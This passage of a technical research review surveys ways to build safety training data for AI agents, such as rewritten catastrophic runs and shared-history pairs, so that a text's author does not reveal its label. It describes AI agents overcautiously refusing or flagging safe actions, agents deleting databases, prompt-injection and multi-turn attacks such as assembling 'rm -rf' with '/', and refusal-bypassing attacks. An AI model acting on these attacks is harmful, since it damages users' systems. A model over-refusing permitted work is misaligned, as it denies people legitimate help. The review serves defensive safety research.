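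According to Liu and colleagues, the rewrites often changed the meaning of the original, especially in problems with several steps. Each rewrite still kept the original solution's reward, so training reinforced faulty reasoning. They give no figures for this variant and didn't test the explanation by scoring the rewrites again. The explanation is plausible because both successful methods above checked every rewrite, but they also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

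The same mistake could do more damage with negative examples. Suppose that in a fifth of the retellings, the agent ends by asking the employee for permission to delete the directory, but the developer's software still labels these runs as catastrophic. Training would then make the agent less likely to ask for permission, and this lesson would carry over most easily because the retellings are in the agent's own voice. The developer can avoid this by labeling each retelling according to what happens when a program replays it, rather than copying the original run's label.

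### Experiments closer to agents and to negatives

Some researchers have rewritten whole agent runs, but only successful ones. In *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026), a planner turns a successful run into directions, and a critic removes anything that gives away the solution or is specific to the software used in the run. An executor then follows the directions to redo the task in the environment. The directions don't appear in the finished run, and the executor has to respond to what it finds instead of copying old tool results. Steps 2 to 4 of the database method could work the same way, with private directions such as "conclude that this directory is an old copy and remove it".

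The closest published case to a rewritten negative involves a model with a single tool. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, wanted GPT-4.1 to stop using the results of Python code as a substitute for mathematical reasoning. To get chosen solutions, they told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints. To get rejected ones, they had it damage those same solutions:

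- They selected the two longest passages that followed a block of code in each solution.
- GPT-4.1 wrote two new versions of each passage, relying too heavily on the code's output and leaving out steps of the argument.
- The code and its output stayed as they were, and the researchers kept only versions with the same intermediate and final results.

Both solutions in each pair thus came from the model in training, and they couldn't be told apart by whether their answers were correct. After DPO, a judge model preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 58.2% of comparisons. The share of reference solution steps missing from the model's solutions fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and accuracy on final answers rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%. However, the score on a separate measure of whether individual steps were sound fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

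Without any training, the instruction that produced the chosen solutions won only 52.7% of comparisons. The trained model did better, which suggests that the rejected solutions contributed something. The researchers didn't train a version on the chosen solutions alone, or on negatives from another model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the negatives helped or whether their voice mattered. The experiment also kept the tool calls fixed and made the surrounding reasoning worse, whereas a catastrophic negative needs a harmful call surrounded by ordinary-looking reasoning.

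The nearest comparison for chat models is in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, whose developers chose refusals that the model wrote itself, under an instruction, over ones written by people. But the two refusals in the printed example differ in content as well as voice. The request is for how to make a computer virus, and the human-written refusal is a general apology that would fit any question, while the model's own specifies what it won't help with. Training a model to prefer a general apology might make it refuse too often whatever the wording, so the comparison is weak evidence that voice matters.

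Other groups have adopted similar methods for models that reason before answering. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model restates refusals from an outside data set in its own words, with one prompt for the reasoning and another for the answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a method called ThinkSafe, which prompts the model to refuse, filters the results with a second model and fine-tunes on what remains. Both methods use refusals as positive examples. A safety-trained model writes refusals readily, but may be much less willing to write the harmful act.

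### Weak points and remedies

An agent that normally protects live data may refuse to retell the deletion, or soften it by making a backup or asking first. The replay in step 5 catches most of this, but discarding every softened version leaves mainly cases where the harm was hard for the policy to see. These resemble real accidents, but other kinds of cases will be missing. One remedy is to have the policy write only the investigation and the mistaken conclusion, and have a program add the fixed call. Another is to change what the agent reads instead of telling it to misbehave. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. It samples several next actions from the target agent after such an attack, some of which are unsafe. This requires no rewriting, but it works only if the agent falls for the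 attack often enough.

When a retelling fails, the mathematics methods put the expert's original back into the data, which is sensible for positives but would restore the source cue for negatives. If a quarter of the negatives stay in the engineer's format and no positives do, the format alone is enough to pick out the chosen response with 62.5% accuracy. Dropping the failures is safer and may lower scores only slightly. When Wang and colleagues trained on successful rewrites alone, the mathematics score fell from 21.1% to 20.3%, and the general score rose from 43.2% to 43.7%.

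Even a successful retelling can contain traces of the instruction. Some are obvious, such as a remark about the example provided. Wang and colleagues told their rewriter not to mention that it was rewriting. *RePO* (2026), which rephrases outside solutions during reinforcement learning, told its model not to hint at having seen any reference material. A search for telltale phrases can catch remarks that still appear.

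Subtler traces are harder to remove. A policy that knows the ending may go straight to `/srv/db` or sound surer than it normally would. Scoring the text without the instruction helps find these traces. Showing the policy a few of its ordinary runs to imitate may also help, since this sharply reduced how often Claude models flagged inserted text as not their own. The prompt can also introduce a new cue. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues suggested stock phrases such as "the computation suggests" for the rejected passages, so DPO could have taught the model to avoid those phrases, although the fall in missing steps suggests that it learned more than that.

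If the developer rewrites only the negatives, the positives are spontaneous runs and the negatives are retellings, so any habit that comes from retelling predicts the label. The developer can avoid this by putting the positives through the same process, with the same instruction and a safe call fixed at the end. Both sides may then sound slightly unlike the agent, but that difference no longer predicts the label. The developer can check whether this worked with a source classifier. In the comparison of seven ways to build safety pairs, the set in which the model had written both sides gave the lowest average attack rate, but those were ordinary samples, not retellings.

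A single retelling also covers only one of the mistakes that could lead to the catastrophic action. The agent might delete the database because it takes it for an old copy, a test volume or a cache that the system will rebuild, and training against one of these mistakes may do little to prevent the others. Wang and colleagues list using only one rewrite per example as a limitation of their method. Removing the reward for diversity lowered the mathematics score from 21.1% to 20.2% and the general score from 43.2% to 40.9%, so variety mattered even there. For agents, variety should come from different mistakes and different servers, because paraphrasing the same mistaken belief would add little.

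The agent's voice can change during training, so that rewrites made at the start no longer match it. Zhao and colleagues point out that even perfect rewrites drift away from the policy as its weights change, and they leave rewriting during training to future work. SuperRL's rewrites, which came from the current policy, show that frequent rewriting doesn't help if nobody checks the meaning. A practical compromise is to sample new safe runs at intervals and redo the rewrites when the agent's style has visibly changed. The probability of the negatives can't show when that has happened, because training is supposed to lower it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) avoids a fixed set of rewrites by having the model learn from its own current output, using a signal it derives from demonstrations in its context. The method is for learning good behaviour, and adapting it to negatives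 would take further work.

The last danger is that the loss could train the agent toward the bad examples. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* warns that imitating failed runs directly would teach an agent the unsafe actions in them. This could happen by accident if someone swaps the chosen and rejected columns or adds the negatives to a fine-tuning set. Such an error does more harm the more successful the rewriting is. In the two-feature example, swapping the labels makes the agent's own deletion 1.65 times as likely when the negatives are foreign, but 148 times as likely when they are in the agent's own voice. The second increase would take an agent from one deletion in a million runs to about one in 7,000.

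Developers can guard against training the model to imitate the negatives by storing them separately from all fine-tuning data and stopping the run if the probability of a few held-out negatives rises in the first steps. A rewriter trained to produce fluent catastrophic runs needs the same care. In Wang and colleagues' design, what the rewriter learns stays in the adapter, so developers can leave it out of the deployed agent.

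## What other changes to the data or training keep style from giving the answer away?

Rewriting is meant to supply dangerous text in the agent's own voice, the emptiest of the four cells. A developer can also leave the engineer's text unchanged and change what training compares it with, or let the agent write everything and correct the agent as it works. Researchers have tried some of these remedies on agents, but almost always against mistakes the agents made often.

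### Safe runs in the same foreign style

The simplest remedy is to add the missing safe examples in the foreign style. The engineer who wrote the blunt deletion also writes runs in the same blunt style that delete only temporary files, and these become positive examples.

Style stops predicting the label only if the engineer wrote both texts in every pair. If the agent and the engineer each supply half of the positives, style remains a strong cue. The agent's own safe runs can instead go into a separate loss term that keeps its ordinary behaviour close to the original.

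In the two-feature example, the half-and-half version also works, but slowly. The pairs that include the agent's text soon reach a large margin, mostly through style, and then have little effect. In the other pairs the style gap is zero, so only the action weight can lower their loss. When their margin reaches 5, the agent's own deletion is 148 times less likely relative to its safe text, compared with 1.65 times originally. This takes about 19 times as many steps. A harmless clean-up in the engineer's style also becomes about 45 times less likely, so the agent has learned to avoid both the deletion and the style.

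The example assumes that what a model learns about danger from text in one style applies fully to text in the other. That assumption didn't hold for the lie detectors trained on foreign text.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds matched sets of agent runs, though it uses them to train a separate guard model that checks tool calls before they execute. Each set contains an unsafe run and two safe ones with the same history up to the risky step. At that step, one safe run refuses and the other finds a safe way to continue. A fourth run uses the same tools for an innocent purpose, so that the guard can't use a tool's name as a sign of danger. The same automated pipeline generates all four runs.

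Adding the innocent runs, while keeping the amount of training data the same, raised the guard's F1 score on a benchmark of single tool calls from 69.2 to 75.2. F1 penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. But after this stage of training, the guard classified 91.1% of unsafe actions correctly and only 69.3% of safe ones, so even with matched data it still flagged safe actions too often.

For agents themselves, the best evidence is still Plaut's experiment, in which training on pairs with foreign text on both sides made agents safer in their own runs. Using the engineer's safe runs as chosen responses might, as a side effect, teach the agent to write bluntly too.

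### One history, two endings

A pair can also share everything up to the decisive step. If $h$ is the history and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the two possible next steps, then

$$\log\pi_\theta(h,a^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(h,a^-\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(a^-\mid x,h),$$

because the probability of the history cancels. It cancels in the reference model too, so the style of the history can't help to separate the pair.

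If the agent wrote the history, the training pair comes close to being an example of dangerous text in the agent's own voice. For example, a developer can take a sandbox run in which the agent has just mistaken `/srv/db` for an old copy, then add deleting it as the rejected step and asking the employee as the chosen step. The developer writes only those two steps.

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested shared histories on agents that control a simulated household robot. When a program detected a safety violation, GPT-4o identified the step responsible and wrote a short correction. The researchers restored the environment to that step, showed the agent the correction and let it try again. They used the new step as the chosen response and the original step as the rejected response, and left the correction out of the training data.

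| | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| Imitation of safe runs | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| DPO on whole safe and unsafe runs | 65.6% | 0.0% |
| Pairs with a shared history | 59.4% | 28.1% |

In one task, the agent had to wipe a dirty plate and then move a peach from the fridge onto it. After DPO on whole runs, the agent put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped. After imitation training, it wiped the plate but then placed the peach over and over. The agent trained on shared histories did the task safely.

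The percentages in the last column match 1, 7, 0 and 9 successes in 32 tasks, so the lead over imitation may be only two tasks. The lead was also small on two variants of the benchmark (35.5% against 34.7%, and 46.9% against 43.4%). The advantage over whole-run DPO is much clearer. Whole runs differ at many steps besides the decisive one, and the model can learn from those differences instead, much as it can learn from style instead of the action in authored negatives. However, the experiment didn't vary who wrote the runs, and the untrained agent broke the safety rules so often that violations were easy to collect.

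When the chosen and rejected examples share the same history, any remaining cue to their source is in the last step. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026), which aims at task success, an expert model writes the chosen step and the policy writes the rejected one. If the expert always begins with a sentence of planning, that sentence identifies the chosen step in every pair. In SafeBranch, the agent writes both steps but sees the correction only when writing the safe one. A judge model therefore discards pairs in which the safe step depends on facts that only the correction supplied. *BranPO* (2026), a method for search agents, avoids both cues by sampling both endings from the policy given the same history. This requires less sampling than generating whole runs, but it works only if the policy sometimes produces the bad ending.

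When a developer adds the deletion by hand, even its spacing could reveal which call is the rejected one. A program can prevent this by writing both calls in the same format, as in the joint re-rendering of tool calls. The type of step can also be a cue. If the rejected step is always a command and the chosen step is always a question, the agent may learn to ask about everything, so some pairs should reward it for deleting temporary files without asking.

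### More than one author

A developer could hire ten engineers to write the negatives instead of one. Suppose each engineer has a habit that appears in all of that engineer's texts and in nobody else's. If one engineer wrote all the negatives, a classifier could identify every one of them by that habit. If ten engineers each wrote a tenth of the negatives, a classifier that looks for one habit would be right only 55% of the time.

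But none of the ten authors writes like the agent. If the agent writes all the positive responses, the rejected response in every pair is still the one it didn't write. Adding more authors could make the problem worse, because how surprising the text is to the agent then becomes a more reliable cue than any one author's habits. The agent would learn to reject a wider range of foreign text, while its own route to the catastrophic action would stay about as likely as before.

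The positives therefore need the same authors as the negatives. If the agent writes a share $q$ of the positives and none of the negatives, a model can identify the chosen response from the agent's style with accuracy $\tfrac12+\tfrac{q}{2}$, which is 55% even when $q$ is a tenth. Within each kind of task, each author should also write the same share of the positives as of the negatives. Otherwise the habits of the more careful authors predict the label.

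Variety gives a better reason than matched runs by one engineer to expect the lesson to carry over, because the agent has to tell safe from dangerous actions in ten styles, and its own style is one more. The evidence is mixed. Using nine generators instead of two improved results for three of four chat models, but a more varied mixture of lies didn't help lie detectors with new kinds of lies. Plaut's pool of 27 models is the nearest test on agents, but it wasn't compared with a smaller pool.

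### Correcting the agent's own continuations

If the developer puts the agent in a risky situation and corrects what it writes there, all the text is in its own voice. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, did this with chat models. Each example has a clean prompt $x$ and a misleading version $\tilde x$, such as a multiple-choice question to which the user has added a wrong answer. The model responds to the misleading version, and a frozen copy that sees the clean one scores every token of the response:

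$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{copy}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training lowers the average of $\delta_t$, which makes tokens less likely if the copy assigns them low probability. Across three models, the rate of agreeing with the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers the copy had generated in advance reduced it only to 11.2%. Because those answers were also in the model's own voice, voice can't explain the difference.

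Han and colleagues also trained an attacker to find prompts that get around each model's refusals. Against two Qwen models, it succeeded on 0% and 1% of requests after on-policy training, and on about 12% and 4% after fine-tuning. The size of on-policy training's advantage is uncertain because the paper's summary figures for the fine-tuned models are inconsistent. The paper doesn't compare on-policy training with DPO.

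*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to five reasoning models. The frozen copy sees an added safety instruction for harmful requests and a different instruction, meant to prevent needless refusals, for harmless ones. On average, models trained this way scored 4.0 points higher on safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning than with ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on refusals it wrote beforehand. Attacks that begin the model's answer for it succeeded less often on all five models. Attacks that revise the prompt in response to the model's replies succeeded more often on three of the five.

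Fu and colleagues chose the safety instruction by testing 30 candidates on the frozen model to find which one turned the most unsafe answers into safe ones. This test would not work well for an agent that almost never deletes a database, because there would be few or no unsafe actions to count.

The loss has the same limitation. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of starting the deletion at some token, and a warned copy has a 0.1% chance. The divergence at that token is about 0.37. If the probabilities are instead one in a million and one in a hundred million, the ratio is the same, but the divergence is about 100,000 times smaller, so these methods mainly correct what the model is already likely to do.

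*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (August 2026) tests a related method on tool-using agents. In its attacks, a user spreads a harmful aim over several turns. For example, the user asks for a function that returns `rm -rf`, then for one that returns `/`, and finally asks the agent to run the two together. The researchers show the same model a version of the task that states the aim openly, and keep its safe replies as training targets for the original conversation. The agent's weights stay frozen, and a small trained encoder condenses the history into eight vectors that steer the next action.

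The researchers trained the encoder on 55 file-system tasks. On 295 tasks in other tool domains, the attacks' success rate fell from 41–63% to 0–7%, depending on the model. There were no needless refusals on 50 harmless tasks. In one set-up, the training took 38 GPU-hours.

The researchers also had other models write the safe targets for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen agent, then tested it on 30 harmful tasks:

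| Author of the safe targets | Successful attacks | Safe stops in situations used for training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | 0.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.3% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.3% | 83.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.7% | 66.3% |

This is rare evidence from agents that the source of safety examples matters. However, the foreign text here was used as positive examples, and the agent had trouble reproducing it even in the training situations. Foreign negatives instead make the loss too easy to satisfy. The frozen weights may also have made foreign targets unusually hard to learn.

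Any of these methods may fail to encounter the catastrophic action. The models in all three studies misbehaved often before training, but ordinary sampling would almost never produce a one-in-a-million deletion for training to correct.

The developer therefore has to build the dangerous situation, for example with the misleading README. If the agent then deletes the database in 10% of runs, a thousand runs produce about 100 deletions, each by a route the agent took itself. The developer could give the frozen copy an extra note saying that the migration never finished, and the copy's scores would correct the agent at the point where it goes wrong. This works only if the copy behaves well once it has the note, which Han and colleagues list among their method's limitations. The method also doesn't directly correct routes that start from situations nobody built.

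### Penalising the use of style

Robotics researchers met a similar problem in adversarial imitation learning, where a robot learns from human demonstrations. A network called a discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's, and the robot earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that discriminators relied on irrelevant details, such as the colour of the gripper or the positions of extra blocks. This got worse as the robot improved, because its behaviour then differed less from the expert's.

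Żołna and colleagues collected early frames from the expert's and the robot's episodes, before either had begun the task, so anything that separates these frames must be irrelevant to it. Whenever the discriminator could tell the frames apart at least as well as chance, training reversed its objective on them. The robot then learned to lift blocks even when the expert's gripper was a different colour, while the standard method did worse. They argue that ordinary regularisation can't remove a systematic difference between sources, and may make the discriminator rely on it more if it is the easier feature to learn.

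For an agent, safe runs by the engineer and safe runs by the agent could play the part of the early frames. With $s$ for the DPO score, the developer would add the penalty

$$\lambda\,\bigl(s(y^{\text{own, safe}})-s(y^{\text{foreign, safe}})\bigr)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the two-feature example, the difference in brackets is three times the style weight. A strong penalty therefore keeps that weight near zero, and the action weight has to do the work. No published study appears to have tried this with catastrophic actions.

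The penalty must compare safe text with safe text. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a reward model to represent two kinds of text so similarly that a second network couldn't tell them apart. With preference labels for clean text only, this raised accuracy on noisy internet text from 67.1% to 70.3%. Both kinds of text contained good and bad answers, but if all the foreign text is dangerous and all the agent's text is safe, the same method would erase the difference in danger along with the difference in style. Żołna and colleagues also tried an earlier technique of this type on their robots and found it inadequate.

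Other recent work on language models limits the discriminator's input. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, reward a model for correct answers that also resemble human ones. They warn that a discriminator given raw text may focus on verbosity, word choice or formatting, so for stories they give it a compressed description instead. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use just eight measures, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. Even then, they found that the discriminator could use length as a shortcut. Their main method keeps refitting the discriminator to the model's latest output, because a fixed one can keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the model's answers from the demonstrations.

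A developer could train a judge on a list of each run's tool calls and their effects, then use the judge's verdicts to reward the agent. The list contains no prose, but it could still reveal a run's source, since the engineer's runs skip the directory check. The agent would also have to take the catastrophic action sometimes for the reward to discourage it.

### The remedies compared

A developer can combine remedies so that one removes a cue that another leaves. For example, the agent can write the shared history in a purpose-built sandbox, and a program can write both final calls.

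| Remedy | Cue removed | Cue left | Evidence on agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-voice rewriting | Most of the foreign style | Traces of the rewriting instruction | None for catastrophic actions | Checking each rewrite |
| Matched positives | The author's style, if both sides of each pair share it | Other habits that differ between the author's safe and dangerous runs | Safer agents after training with foreign text on both sides | Writing safe runs as well |
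| Shared history | Everything before the decisive step | Wording, format and kind of the last step | Safe completion of household tasks up from 3.1% to 28.1% | Finding the step and restoring the environment |
| Several authors on both sides | Individual habits | The agent's voice, if it appears only in positives | A pool of 27 models, not compared with a smaller one | Getting both kinds of run from every author |
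| The agent's own continuations | Foreign style | None from authorship, but unbuilt situations are missing | Attack success down from 41–63% to 0–7%, for frequent failures | Building situations and sampling runs |
| Penalty on style | Differences between safe texts from the two sources | Cues that appear only in dangerous text | None for catastrophic actions | Extra safe runs and tuning |
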